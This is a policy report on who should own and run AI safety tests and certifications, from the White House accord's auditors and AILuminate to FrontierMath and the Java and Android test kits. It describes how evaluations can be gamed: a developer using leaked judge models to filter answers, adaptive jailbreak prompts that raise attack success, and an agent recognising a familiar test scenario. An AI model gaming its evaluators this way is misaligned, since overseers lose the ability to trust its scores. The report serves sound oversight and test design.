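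The external auditor checks whether the controls are "operating as intended", but the company decides what is intended. If the coding agent's developer set its limit at a failure rate of 10 percent, an auditor could honestly report that the controls were working as intended while the agent damaged files in one task out of twelve. This is close to the Frontier Model Forum's confirmatory assessment, in which the developer keeps control of the tests and the pass mark. The wording would also allow an evaluator to bring its own harness, but no company has to agree to that.

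The companies accepted deadlines in December. Stan reports that a roadmap for technical safety controls and the hiring of the auditor are both due on 31 December, but the minimum internal standards for those controls are not due until 31 January 2027. The auditor could therefore start work a month before there is a standard to audit against, and it has no deadline for finishing.

The accord does not settle who is qualified to be an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai points out that two developers could keep the same promise with assessments of very different rigour. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, an article for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) still calls the accord a path towards self-regulation and in many ways a positive step, while accepting that it leaves questions open. Speed counts in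 its favour, because if the companies keep to their dates, all six will have outside auditors a year before California has to finish its rules.

### AIUC-1, a private certificate

Buyers of AI agents can already ask for AIUC-1 certification. The AI Underwriting Company, or AIUC, owns the scheme and also sells insurance against AI agent failures. Audit firms such as Desai's company, Schellman, check applicants against the standard, and outside testers run the quarterly technical tests.

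AIUC now has a joint offering with the AICPA, the American accountants' professional body. Desai describes it as a pairing of AIUC-1 with a SOC 2 examination, in which an accounting firm reports on a company's controls over areas such as data security. SOC 2 covers the organisation around the agent, including who can access customers' data, and many business customers already ask their suppliers for it. The AIUC-1 tests are meant to cover what SOC 2 does not establish about the agent's behaviour, such as whether it will delete the wrong folder. The pairing makes sense because, as Desai notes, people who understand how models behave are not automatically qualified to judge a company's controls, or vice versa.

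Quarterly testing is frequent for certification, but an agent that changes every three weeks would go through about four versions between tests. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks. They want each finding to include the conditions under which it holds and to expire automatically when those conditions change.

An insurer that owns a standard has a financial reason to make it accurate, since it may have to pay for damage caused by an agent it certified. Few other assessors carry that risk. But the incentive covers only insured losses. If a policy pays out at most $50 million, the insurer loses no more from a disaster that costs billions than from an accident that costs $50 million, so it has little reason to fund tests for disaster risks.

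### Shopping for a lenient assessor

Competition among assessors can lower standards as well as raise them, because a developer that chooses its own assessor can shop around for a lenient one, even if every assessor is honest. Suppose five firms each build a test for the coding agent, and each test has a 20 percent chance of passing an agent that should fail. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one of them passes a bad agent is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67 percent. The developer can hire the firms one after another, publish the pass and withhold the other results. At the level 1 prices above, all five audits would cost between $1.5 million and $3 million, which a frontier developer can afford. If every developer had to use a single harness with the same error rate, and could use it only once, the bad agent would pass 20 percent of the time, though every certificate would then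 share that harness's blind spots.

Agreeing on a narrow scope is even easier. Desai gives the example of an evaluator who accepts a limited assignment and writes a favourable report, which customers take as an endorsement of the whole system. An assessor of the coding agent could look only at files and leave out passwords. Desai is also wary of firms that assess controls they helped design.

Auditors of frontier models also have very few potential clients. Only six companies signed the White House accord. An assessor that specialises in their models can hardly avoid depending on one or two of them for income, and also for access if its staff work inside a developer's offices. Brundage and colleagues cite the accounting scandals at Enron and Wirecard to warn of the risks when auditors earn most of their revenue from a few large companies. Experiments with pollution auditors in India suggest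 that it matters who chooses and pays the auditor. In *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, Aswad (2026) questions whether Anthropic's approach to letting outsiders evaluate its models will produce meaningful oversight.

Defenders of private assessment accept most of this and propose remedies. The first is accreditation, which would keep out incompetent firms and could threaten lenient ones with expulsion. Brundage and colleagues want a tiered programme, standard terms of engagement that make it harder to shop for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods before people move between auditors and developers. Under their proposal, the audited company would no longer pay at level 3. These would be real improvements, but the Frontier Model Forum says accreditation for such assessors is at an early stage, and the six companies have to choose their auditors before it is ready.

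Disclosure could come sooner. Desai wants assessors to reveal commercial relationships before they start, explain their methods and state clearly what they left out. That would solve much of the problem of narrow scopes, at least for customers who read the report. It would stop developers from shopping among assessors only if they also had to disclose the assessments they abandoned or failed. A public record of every engagement, made on the day it begins, would do that. Neither SB 813 nor the published terms of the accord require such a record.

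The last remedy is liability. An assessor that might have to compensate the victims of a careless audit has a reason to be strict, even with a client it wants to keep. SB 813 adds little to that pressure, since it creates no liability solely for failing to comply with a standard under the law. Someone harmed by a certified agent would have to rely on existing law and show what the assessor missed, which is difficult without seeing the tests. The rule on redactions could help, because it requires an IVO to keep unredacted versions for five years, and a court could ask for them.

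## The case for dividing ownership between an open runner and hidden tests

Supporters of divided ownership would give each part of the harness a different owner. The runner would be open-source software such as Inspect, so that outsiders could find faulty scorers. A custodian with no stake in who passes would keep the test items secret, so that they stay out of developers' training data. A separate body would review the results and grant the mark.

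For the coding agent, this would mean anyone could download the program that runs the tasks and compares the disk before and after. The developer could practise on sample tasks, but only the custodian would have the 400 used for certification. A certification body would read the scores and the log and decide whether the agent had met the 1 percent limit. It couldn't weaken the test to please a client, because it wouldn't own the test.

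Two existing programmes come close to this arrangement. The US government runs one for encryption software, and an industry association runs the other for chatbots.

### Fresh tests from a government server

Encryption products rely on published algorithms, and a product that computes one wrongly may be insecure or incompatible with others. In 1995 NIST and the Canadian government set up a programme to check that products compute the approved algorithms correctly. According to NIST's *Cryptographic Algorithm Validation Program*, a server now generates the tests and marks the answers.

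SHA-256, an algorithm that turns a message of almost any length into a hash of 256 bits, makes a convenient example. Fussell (2024), in *ACVP Protocol*, sets out the exchange between the server and the laboratory testing the product:

1. The laboratory's software logs in and registers what the product can do. It might state that the product computes SHA-256 for messages of any length from 0 to 65,535 bits.
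2. The server opens a test session and generates a set of messages to match.
3. The laboratory downloads the messages and runs them through the product. If one of them were the three letters "abc", a correct product would return a hash beginning ba7816bf.
4. The laboratory sends the hashes back, and the server reports which are right. After a failure, the vendor can repair the product, but the laboratory must then submit answers to the entire set again before it expires.
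5. Once everything has passed, the laboratory asks for a certificate that ties the result to a particular product and operating environment. NIST adds the product to a public list.

*ACVP Secure Hash Algorithm (SHA) JSON Specification* (Celi, 2026) describes several kinds of test messages. Functional tests use random data. Another test starts from one random message and computes 100,000 hashes in a chain, building each input from earlier results, so one mistake makes every later result wrong. An optional test repeats a short string until the message is several gigabytes long, which can expose software that miscounts the length of very large inputs.

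NIST can be open about almost all of this. The code that generates and checks the tests is public (NIST's *Automated Cryptographic Validation Test System Generators and Validators*, 2022), and anyone can practise on a free demonstration server. Only accredited laboratories can use the production server, which is the sole route to a certificate. Each set of messages counts towards a certificate only once, so a leaked set is no use to the next vendor. A vendor could not memorise the answers in advance either, since there are 2²⁵⁶ possible messages of 256 bits alone, so the practical way to pass is to compute SHA-256 correctly.

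The vendor also keeps its secrets, because NIST receives only the product's answers. A dishonest vendor could therefore submit answers produced by other software, and the programme relies on the laboratory to prevent this.

Ownership is concentrated in NIST, which writes the tests, runs the server, issues the certificates and, through a separate programme, accredits the laboratories. This concentration is easier to accept because NIST doesn't sell encryption products. Three engineers at Cisco, which does sell them, created the original protocol, but that gave Cisco little chance to favour its own products because the protocol is public and NIST's server picks the messages.

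The method works because every message has one correct hash, which the server can compute. Parts of a safety test could work the same way. A program could generate thousands of folder layouts for the coding agent, and the disk comparison would score them all. But an agent that has learned to spare the backup in one scenario may recognise the same scenario with new file names. People still have to think of new situations that might lead an agent to delete things, and no server can compute whether the agent reported its work honestly. Safety tests therefore depend much more on items that people write in advance and must keep secret.

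### AILuminate's practice and official prompts

AILuminate is a benchmark that measures how often a chatbot gives an unacceptable answer to a harmful or risky request. MLCommons, a nonprofit association that grew out of a project to measure the speed of AI hardware and software, developed it with the AI Verify Foundation, another nonprofit that supports open testing tools. Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025), in *AILUMINATE*, describe version 1.0, which covers twelve categories of hazard:

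- The physical hazards are violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, suicide and self-harm, and weapons of indiscriminate harm.
- The nonphysical hazards are nonviolent crimes, hate, defamation, and violations of privacy and intellectual property.
- Sexual content and specialised advice (on elections, money, health or law) count as hazards only in some contexts.

Three suppliers wrote most of the prompts, and MLCommons owns them all. It drew two sets at random from the same pool, one for practice and one for the official test. Each set has 12,000 prompts, 1,000 for each hazard. Because the sets are alike, a system that does much better on the practice prompts has probably learned those prompts instead of becoming safer. MLCommons also keeps reserve prompts that it can rotate into the official set. At first it published only a tenth of the practice prompts and supplied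 the rest on request, but it now describes the whole practice set as public.

The code for ModelBench, the software that runs the test, is public. ModelBench sends each prompt to the chatbot, passes the answer to a group of judge models, stores their verdict and produces the report. MLCommons uses several judges because a single one might favour systems from its own developer. To train the judges, it had three human raters vote on the label for each sample answer.

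Outsiders can't inspect the judges, however. Ghosh and colleagues explain that MLCommons keeps secret which models it uses and how it combines their votes. A developer that had the judges could use them to block every answer from its own chatbot that they would mark as unsafe. The chatbot would get a perfect score and still give harmful answers that the judges missed. This is a problem for divided ownership, which seems to put the scorer with the open software. NIST can publish its scorer because a vendor gains nothing by reading it. A scorer that is an AI model may have to stay with the hidden items, and the public can then check only the software around it.

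A model's grade depends on how it compares with a reference model. MLCommons divides the share of the model's answers that the judges marked as unsafe by the same share for the reference. The reference is whichever of the two best-scoring models with fairly open weights and fewer than 15 billion parameters gave more unsafe answers. The table shows what the rules would mean if the reference gave 120 unsafe answers to the 12,000 official prompts, a rate of 1 percent.

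| Grade | Rule | Unsafe answers out of 12,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | No more than 0.1 percent unsafe | 0 to 12 |
| Very Good | No more than half the reference rate | 13 to 60 |
| Good | Between 0.5 and 1.5 times the reference rate | 61 to 179 |
| Fair | From 1.5 to just under 3 times the reference rate | 180 to 359 |
| Poor | At least 3 times the reference rate | 360 or more |

"Good" therefore means about as safe as the best small open models, which may not be safe enough for a particular buyer. If those models improve, a chatbot can drop a grade without changing. MLCommons tuned the judges to miss as few unsafe answers as possible, so they wrongly mark many safe ones as unsafe. The same bias affects the reference models' scores, which reduces its effect on the grades, but the margin of error for one chatbot can still span more than one grade.

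Hiding the prompts doesn't make them hard enough, either. They imitate naive users and users who know a few tricks, such as claiming to be a safety researcher, but not expert attackers. In a preliminary study for MLCommons, the company PRISM Eval had a tool revise its attack prompts based on the tested model's responses, and the prompts' success rate rose from 8 to 78 percent in fewer than five steps. MLCommons has since drafted a separate benchmark for such attacks.

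### Who controls AILuminate

The companies whose products AILuminate tests also help run it. MLCommons' board balances academics, small companies and large ones. The working group that designed the benchmark was open to anyone and made decisions by consensus, but there was no public comment period. Employees of Google, Meta and Nvidia co-wrote the paper, and one of the three chairs works for Google. MLCommons chose to include Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in the first results, while companies that sponsored the work could decide whether to appear.

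This arrangement gives the benchmark expertise and money, and it lets rivals object when one of them tries to skew the rules in its own favor. But it is hard to call the custodian neutral, because industry employees helped decide what counts as an unsafe answer, and a consensus rule gives any determined participant a chance to delay a strict definition.

MLCommons can punish cheating. It can ban a developer that tunes a system to selectively refuse the tested topics, or that advertises a grade for a product whose weights, instructions or safeguards differ from those of the tested version. It also owns the AILuminate name, and its trademark terms restrict the name to factual references to the benchmark and its officially published results.

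In February 2026 MLCommons announced a programme for companies that want to show their AI is reliable. Developers will be able to use its private benchmarks before release, first for practice and then for an official result (MLCommons, 2026). It also plans a simple risk label for buyers. KPMG, Google, Microsoft and Qualcomm back the programme. If MLCommons issues the labels itself, it will control them as well as the test items and the judges, with support from companies that want good labels. Full separation would require another organisation to decide who gets a label.

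### Which tests a government should write

The custodian of the hidden tests doesn't have to write them all. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* (Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, 2025) argues that the best author depends on the test. It considers four arrangements: a government institute writes the test itself, writes it with contractors, pays independent groups to write it, or leaves it to AI companies.

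They would first ask who can write a given test. That depends on the cost, the expertise required in both the risk and the testing method, and whether the writers need classified information or deep access to a model. For example, a test of a model with downloadable weights may need writers who can retrain the model, because criminals could retrain it too.

Among those able to write a test, they would pick the most suitable by weighing speed against independence. If a risk is urgent and no good test exists, the quickest test author may be best. If a failure would mostly hurt outsiders, the test author should share the public's interest in preventing it, which favours government. A company with a conflict of interest may still write a test if a public body could tell whether the test works.

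Thurnherr and colleagues apply this to three cases. They recommend that a government institute write tests of whether a model gives detailed instructions for advanced biological weapons, because these tests could require classified information and extensive access to the model. For tests of whether a model helps people use unclassified biological knowledge to build a weapon, they recommend that governments pay several independent groups to write them, and perhaps also require companies to write tests that others can verify. They recommend the same for tests of whether people can misuse a model for cyberattacks through its ordinary interface.

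The paper doesn't specify how much each criterion should count, and the criteria can conflict. The company that could write an urgent test fastest may also gain the most from making it easy. Several of the paper's 15 authors also worked for organisations that develop evaluations, including Apollo and the UK institute. Still, the method helps divide the work. The coding agent's file test needs no secrets or special access, so independent groups could write it with public money and hand the items to the custodian.

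The memo also suggests that public bodies should negotiate access to models for independent testers, which would make the testers less dependent on the companies.

### Testing a secret model with secret items

Even a neutral custodian has to send its test items to the model, which usually runs on the developer's servers. The first official test could therefore give the developer a copy of all 400 tasks used to test the coding agent.

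Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, define the difficulty with four sets of information. The model's owner has private information, P_M, and needs certain information from the evaluator, R_M. The evaluator has private information, P_E, and needs certain information from the owner, R_E. If P_M overlaps with R_E, the evaluator needs something the owner wants to hide. If P_E also overlaps with R_M, each needs something the other wants to hide, and they have a mutual privacy problem.

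Developers want to hide a model's weights, design, training data and safeguards from competitors and from people who would misuse them. Evaluators may need some of that information, as well as a version of the model without safeguards. They also need to know that the version they test is the one customers get. Evaluators want to hide their test items and sometimes their scoring methods. The developer doesn't strictly need to see the items, but it may want to watch the evaluator to make sure nobody steals the model or goes beyond the agreed tests.

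Evaluators usually reach a model through an interface that the developer operates, so the developer could record everything they send. Some developers offer not to retain customers' data, but Bucknall and colleagues doubt that an evaluator could verify such a promise. The makers of ARC-AGI, a benchmark of visual puzzles, tested OpenAI's o3 only on a "semi-private" set and withheld their fully private puzzles because they worried about leaks.

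There are three ways to let the model and the items meet without either side seeing too much, and each has a cost:

- A trusted intermediary could see both the model and the items, run the test and tell each side only what it needs to know. This requires no new technology, but the developer has to give up some control, and both sides have to trust the intermediary.
- Cryptography could help, but so far researchers have used zero-knowledge proofs only to protect the model, while its owner still sees the whole audit. Bucknall and colleagues knew of no work that would guarantee an evaluator that the developer isn't recording the items.
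- A trusted execution environment, or secure enclave, could hold the model and the items together. Researchers demonstrated this in 2024, but only for simple benchmarks, and the evaluator could see the model's architecture.

In July, NIST launched its AI Technology Evaluation, in which it acts as a "neutral 3rd party" between data owners and model developers (NIST 2026). Data owners submit test data that nobody else can see, developers submit models, and NIST runs the tests and publishes the scores. According to NIST's *FAQs*, it protects both data and models under the government's rules for sensitive unclassified information, and its reports don't endorse any product. That would leave certification to somebody else, as divided ownership requires. But participation is voluntary, and the programme began with results from one model on three tests, covering quantum dots, genomic data and events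 in videos. It hasn't yet shown that a leading developer would hand over an unreleased model for a safety test.

Some people think evaluators should share more with developers. After METR, then called ARC, audited one of Anthropic's models, Anthropic concluded that it could have helped the auditors find more worrying behaviour if it had known more about their methods. Bucknall and colleagues accept that developers often know best how to test their own models, but they argue that a developer can share that knowledge without seeing the test items. They add that keeping evaluators independent may justify leaving them to rediscover a few things for themselves. They also suggest accrediting evaluators and keeping only the most sensitive tests secret, in response to those who want the public to be able to judge the tests.

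### FrontierMath and its funder

A test can be hidden from the public and still be open to a company it measures. This happened with FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. Epoch released the first version of its paper on 7 November 2024 without mentioning that OpenAI had paid for the work. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that o3 had solved about 25 percent of the problems, up from a previous best of 2 percent. Epoch revised the paper the same day to disclose the funding.

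The forum post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* made the dispute public in January 2025. Most of the mathematicians who had written problems believed that only Epoch would use them, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. Epoch admitted that its contract had limited what it could say and that it should have insisted on telling its contributors.

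Epoch AI then stated in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that OpenAI commissioned 300 problems, owns them, and has access to the problems and solutions except for a holdout set of 50. That set wasn't finished when the dispute began, so Epoch couldn't yet use it to confirm o3's score. OpenAI had agreed not to train on the problems, but only verbally. OpenAI said it had neither trained on them nor used them to guide o3's development.

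Even if that is true, access can help. A company that knows the problems can see which skills they require, or use scores to choose between two versions of a model. OpenAI's competitors had no such access. AILuminate offers the same practice prompts to every developer.

Epoch was more careful with its next set of problems, the harder Tier 4. It gave OpenAI 28 of the 48 problems with their solutions and kept the other 20 to itself. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro, an OpenAI model from 2025, solved eight problems across two runs by Epoch, five of them from the held-out set. The holdout set makes it possible to compare the two groups, and the model solved 25 percent of the problems OpenAI had never seen and 11 percent of those it had. The numbers are small, and the two groups may differ in difficulty, but the result gives no sign that access inflated the score.

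Epoch AI now discloses alongside the results that OpenAI funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to part of it. On 12 June 2026, it released a major update that addressed errors in 42 percent of the problems. The revised benchmark has 338 problems, of which 12 are public. Secrecy probably made the errors harder to find, since few outsiders could check the private problems.

A hidden safety test could go wrong in the same way as FrontierMath if its custodian needed a developer's money, although FrontierMath doesn't measure safety and no certificate depends on it. At a minimum, the custodian would have to name its funders and everyone with access before publishing the first score, put the ban on training in writing, and finish the holdout set before giving a developer any of the other items.

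Supporters of public, private and divided ownership disagree on several questions that evidence can help answer. They dispute whether owning a test kit gives a company power over its rivals, whether the people who write an open suite can steer it, and whether one official suite is enough. They also dispute whether published tests lead to more gaming than secret ones, whether open or closed tools are more accurate, and whether those who pay for a test or provide access to the model end up controlling the test.

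## Java and Android: whether owning the test kit gives power over rivals

Sun Microsystems, an American computer company, created the programming language Java and owned the tests that other companies' versions had to pass, including those of its competitors. Sun used the tests to restrain Microsoft, a much larger company, and later offered them to a charity only on terms the charity couldn't accept. Google gave away the main test suite for Android, its phone software, but still kept a great deal of control over phone makers.

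### Specification, reference implementation and test kit

Sun designed Java so that a programmer could write a program once and run it on any computer. This works only if every company's version of Java behaves the same way. Each Java standard therefore has a written specification of what Java must do, a working version called the reference implementation, and a test kit that checks other versions against the specification.

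From December 1998 a membership body called the Java Community Process produced all three. One member acted as "specification lead" for each standard and owned its test kit. Sun was the lead for the standard edition of Java, used on ordinary desktop computers and servers.

A company whose product passed the kit's tests could call it Java and also received patent licences. The Apache Software Foundation, a charity that supports open-source projects, explains that the members who wrote a specification had to license any patents that every implementation would infringe. The specification lead passed those licences on to every version that passed the tests. This stopped members from steering a standard towards their own patents and then demanding royalties. But a company without access to the kit could still be sued for patent infringement, even if it had written a perfect version of Java.

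Sun had used a simpler form of this arrangement since 1995, when it began to license Java to other companies by contract. The kit grew quickly, from about 300 tests in the January 1996 version to more than 8,000 in the February 1997 version, according to *Sun Microsystems, Inc. v. Microsoft Corp* (Whyte, 1998), a federal judge's order in the first big dispute over the kit.

One of the most important tests was the Signature Test, which compares the public functions in a product with Sun's official list and reports any that the company has added, removed or changed. If one company adds a useful function to a standard part of Java, programmers will use it, and their programs will then fail on everyone else's version. The test therefore reports an added function even if it works perfectly.

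### Sun v. Microsoft

Microsoft licensed Java from Sun in March 1996 for $3.75 million a year. The contract let Microsoft modify Sun's code, but each new browser or operating system that contained Java had to pass Sun's tests before it went on sale.

On 30 September 1997 Microsoft released Internet Explorer 4.0 and advertised it with Sun's "Java Compatible" mark. Sun ran the browser through the test kit within a week, and it failed. It produced about 900 errors on the Signature Test and failed all 239 tests of the Java Native Interface (JNI), which connects Java programs to code written for a particular kind of computer. Sun sued on 7 October.

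The figure of 900 errors made the browser look worse than it was. According to Whyte, 792 of them came from a single missing component, which the contract let Microsoft leave out of the browser if it made the component available elsewhere. Microsoft said the others came from deliberate changes that the contract also allowed. It appeared to accept that Sun's test results were accurate, so the court had to decide whether Microsoft was entitled to sell a browser that behaved this way.

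In March 1998 Whyte barred Microsoft from using the mark on the browser and a related programming tool until they passed Sun's tests. Microsoft had argued that it didn't need to pass every test, since Explorer 3.0 had failed 15 of them and Sun had demanded repairs for only two. Whyte concluded from the same facts that a product had to pass every test unless Sun indicated otherwise, which left Sun free to decide which failures to allow.

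In a second order, in November 1998, Whyte gave Microsoft 90 days to make Windows 98 and Internet Explorer support JNI and pass the tests, or stop selling them. Microsoft also had to switch off its additions to the Java language by default in its programming tools and warn anyone who turned them on. Whyte refused to halt sales of the tools at once, because that would have hurt outside programmers who relied on them. Microsoft estimated that reworking one of these tools would take 180 days and cost about $5 million.

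JNI didn't exist when Sun and Microsoft signed their contract. Microsoft had its own ways of connecting Java to Windows, and it argued that Sun couldn't add a feature to Java and then test for it. Whyte found that the contract probably allowed Sun to do so. Sun could therefore change what a competitor had to build by updating the standard and the kit, although Microsoft could still offer its own interfaces alongside Sun's.

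The appeals court lifted the second order in August 1999. Schroeder (1999), writing for the court, agreed that Microsoft had probably broken the contract, but found that Whyte had not decided whether passing the tests was a limit on the licence or a separate promise. If it was a limit, selling a product that failed was copyright infringement, and the court could presume that it harmed Sun. If it was only a promise, this was an ordinary contract dispute and Sun would have to show the harm. Whyte later restored the order under the law on unfair competition. This had little immediate effect because, according to the analysts Directions on Microsoft (2000), Microsoft said it had already complied. Microsoft never appealed the order about the mark.

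The companies settled in January 2001. Microsoft paid Sun $20 million, gave up the mark and kept a limited right to ship its ageing version of Java. Sun then won a court order requiring Microsoft to include Sun's Java in Windows, but an appeals court overturned it in 2003. Directions on Microsoft predicted in *Sun Injunction Reversed; Patent Suit Progresses* (2003) that the ruling would end built-in Java support in Windows XP. The tests had helped Sun stop an incompatible version of Java, but not get a compatible one onto people's computers.

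This is the best example for supporters of proprietary test kits. Sun accused Microsoft of trying to "pollute" Java with a version that tied programs to Windows, which would have hurt many programmers if it had worked. Sun found the fault within a week because it had a business to protect, and it could pay for years of litigation. A volunteer project might have only published the test results.

But Sun won the first order on its trademark and the second on its contract with Microsoft, not by keeping the tests to itself. The contract described the tests as "publicly available", and Microsoft could run them. An open kit would have found the same errors in Internet Explorer, and its owner could have obtained the first order too if it had also held a trademark and the money to defend it.

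### Apache Harmony and the field-of-use restriction

In May 2005 the Apache Software Foundation began writing Harmony, an open-source version of Java's standard edition, without using Sun's code. Apache had reason to expect Sun's cooperation, because in 2002 it had helped win a change to the Java Community Process rules that allowed open-source versions, and Sun had publicly promised that others could implement the standards Sun led as open source.

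Apache asked Sun for the test kit in August 2006. The rules entitled charities to a free kit, and Sun agreed that Apache should have one, so price wasn't the problem. The kit wasn't secret either, since Sun had released the source code of its tests in 2004 under a licence that let people read the tests but not run them.

The two sides disagreed about a field-of-use restriction, a licence term that limits where people may use a product. Apache gave the example of someone who installs a tested copy of Harmony on an ordinary Dell desktop computer. The terms would have allowed this. But they would have forbidden it if the owner put the same computer in a closed cabinet, as an information kiosk in a shopping mall or part of an airport X-ray machine, even though the software would be identical and pass the same tests.

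InfoQ couldn't obtain the test kit's licence for its article *Apache Harmony Questions Sun Regarding JCK License Terms*, but Apache's representative, Geir Magnusson, pointed to similar wording in the licence for Sun's own Java software. That licence covered programs for "general purpose desktop computers and servers", and he observed that a strict reading left out laptops.

Apache couldn't accept such a limit, because an open-source licence has to let people use the software for any purpose. It also rejected in advance any exception that applied only to Apache's licence, because people may redistribute Apache's code under other licences, which the exception wouldn't cover. Apache could still publish Harmony untested, but then it couldn't call Harmony compatible with Java, and Harmony's users would have no assurance about the patents.

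After eight months of private talks, Magnusson (2007) published *Open Letter to Sun Microsystems*, which accused Sun of protecting parts of its commercial Java business at the expense of open software. He cited two rules Sun had agreed to in writing. A specification lead could not restrict anyone's right to create or distribute an independent version, and had to license the necessary patents free of charge to any compatible version. He gave Sun 30 days to offer acceptable terms or explain publicly why it couldn't.

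Sun replied that it had considered the matter private and needed time. It had a commercial reason to refuse, because it sold licences for Java on phones and other devices, and a free version that people could put on any device would have competed with them. Tom Ball, a critic quoted by InfoQ, called the letter a marketing ploy, because the deadline fell during Sun's annual Java conference and because Harmony, with about 95 percent of the functions written, would still have failed thousands of tests. He may have been right about the timing, but a project with thousands of hidden faults needs the kit more than a finished one does, because it would use the kit to find them.

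Oracle, a large software company, had called on Sun to give Apache the kit without restrictions. It changed its position after it bought Sun in 2010 and began to profit from the restriction. As the kit's new owner, Oracle also refused to give it to Apache without restrictions, according to *Apache Threatens to Leave Java Community if Oracle Refuses Test Kit License* (Rashid, 2010).

Oracle did give a reason beyond its own sales. *Quick Thoughts on Oracle/Apache and the Java TCK*, a summary by the programmer headius of the committee minutes from October 2010, describes a fear of forks, modified copies that develop separately from the original. Apache's licence lets anyone change Harmony and sell the result without publishing the changes, so the market might fill with versions that were almost compatible. Oracle offered easier terms to projects based substantially on OpenJDK, the free version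 of Java that Sun had released, but they had to use the General Public License, which requires anyone who distributes a modified copy to share its source code.

The ban on kiosks was much better suited to protecting sales of Java for devices than to protecting compatibility. Forks were a reasonable worry after Microsoft's conduct, but the ban did little to prevent them, since an incompatible copy on an office desktop would cause just as much confusion as one on a kiosk. Apache also pointed out that anyone who modified Harmony would need their own kit licence and would have to rerun the tests before calling the result compatible.

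The Java Community Process had rules, elections and a committee, but they did not get Oracle to change its terms for the test kit. Two prominent committee members, Doug Lea and Josh Bloch, said the terms fairly clearly broke the rules, and Oracle declined to discuss what it called a legal matter. IBM had backed Apache, but it moved its developers to OpenJDK in October 2010 and later voted for Oracle's next version of Java despite its own objections. Apache resigned from the committee on 9 December 2010, just after winning re-election with 95 percent support, and shut down Harmony the following year.

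Few people lost software they used. headius estimated that 99 percent of Java developers ran one of the standard versions, and thought OpenJDK had left open-source Java stronger than ever. The public did get a free, well-maintained Java, but the owner of the test kit decided which free versions could compete.

### The enterprise edition before and after it opened

Apache had obtained more than 15 other Java test kits over the years, and none came with a field-of-use restriction. They included Sun's kit for Java EE, the enterprise edition, which companies use to build large business systems that run on servers. So a company can own a test kit without imposing such terms, but Sun imposed them on the edition that could have competed with its device business.

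Apache still depended on Oracle for access to the test kits. Its enterprise server, TomEE, passed the tests for part of Java EE 6 in 2011, but after its break with the Java Community Process, Apache had no access to the kits for versions 7 and 8. In 2017 Oracle announced it would hand Java EE to the Eclipse Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts open-source projects. Oracle kept the Java name, so Eclipse renamed the platform Jakarta EE. Eclipse also published the test kit's source code.

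| | Java EE under Sun and Oracle | Jakarta EE under the Eclipse Foundation |
|---|---|---|
| Who can run the official kit | Holders of a licence from Sun or Oracle | Anyone, free of charge |
| How a product qualifies | The licensee passes the kit under the terms of its licence | The vendor runs the kit, publishes the results and files a public request |
| Certified servers | More than a dozen for Java EE 6 | More than a dozen for Jakarta EE 8 |
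| Who decides when a vendor disputes a test | Sun or Oracle as specification lead, with an appeal to the committee | The team that maintains the specification, in a public issue tracker |
| Who controls the mark | Sun, then Oracle | The Eclipse Foundation, which licenses it to members |

The number of certified products is weak evidence either way, because big vendors such as IBM and Red Hat could get a licence under the old system and certified easily. The change mattered to outsiders such as Apache, whose TomEE qualified again in 2021, for part of Jakarta EE 9.1, without anyone at Apache having to negotiate with Oracle.

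Disputes over tests also became easier to follow. Under Sun's contract with Microsoft, the two companies discussed the 15 failures of Explorer 3.0 privately, and a competitor would have learned only from the later court papers which ones Sun excused. A Jakarta EE vendor that thinks a test contradicts the specification has to make the argument in public. If the team agrees, it can exclude the test for everyone.

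Nobody can tell how much of TomEE's return was due to the open kit and how much to the new owner, however, because several things changed besides the kit. Oracle gave up its leading role, and Jakarta EE dropped the single reference implementation, so no company's product is the official example any more. Vendors also had to rework their software when Jakarta EE 9 renamed the standard's components, a consequence of Oracle's hold on the Java name. Many businesses had already moved to other ways of building server software, which made control of the standard less valuable and probably easier for Oracle to give up.

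Even Jakarta EE is only partly open. Anyone may change a copy of the tests, but a vendor must pass the official version to claim compatibility. To display the logo, it must also join the foundation and sign a trademark agreement.

### Android's open tests and closed licence

Google used parts of Harmony in Android but never claimed that Android was compatible with Java. In 2010 Oracle sued Google over Android's use of Java, and the US Supreme Court ruled for Google in 2021. Google was rich enough to do without the Java name and to fight in court for more than a decade, which Apache could hardly have done.

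Google faced the same problem with Android that Sun had faced with Java. Hundreds of companies can take Android's source code and change it, and an app written for one phone may then fail on another. To prevent this, Google publishes the Compatibility Definition Document, which states what a device must do, and the Compatibility Test Suite (CTS), which checks much of it automatically. Device makers can download the suite and run it themselves, with no fees or required certification, according to the Android Open Source Project's *Compatibility Program Overview*. The written document also covers requirements that software can't test. For example, software can check that the graphics functions respond correctly, but not that the picture looks right on the screen, according to the project's *Android Compatibility Definition Document*.

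By these standards Android's tests are more open than Java's ever were under Sun. But most phone buyers want Google's app store, the Play Store, and apps such as Maps, which are not part of the open-source code. According to the Android Open Source Project's *Android Compatibility program overview*, a device that passes the tests is "eligible" for the ecosystem, which includes "potential licensure" of the Play Store. Google still decides whether to grant that licence. It also writes the compatibility document, after consulting phone makers, and can withhold the Play Store from devices that run obsolete versions of Android (Android Open Source Project's *Compatibility Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*).

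The tests for that licence may go beyond CTS, and outsiders may not be able to get all of them. *Are STS/GTS still required for GMS certification?* (c q, 2023), a tester's post on a public forum, lists four suites that came up in a web search on testing for Google's apps, including a Google Test Suite. The tester found public packages for CTS and one other suite, but not for the Google Test Suite.

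### The European case against Google

Google also required manufacturers that wanted the Play Store and Google's search app on any of their devices to sign an "anti-fragmentation agreement". This barred them from selling any device with an incompatible version of Android, even a device without Google apps.

Suppose a manufacturer sells ten phone models with the Play Store and wants to try an eleventh with a rival's modified Android. The eleventh would use nothing from Google except code that Google gives away. Under the agreement, the manufacturer could still lose the Play Store on the other ten if it sold the eleventh.

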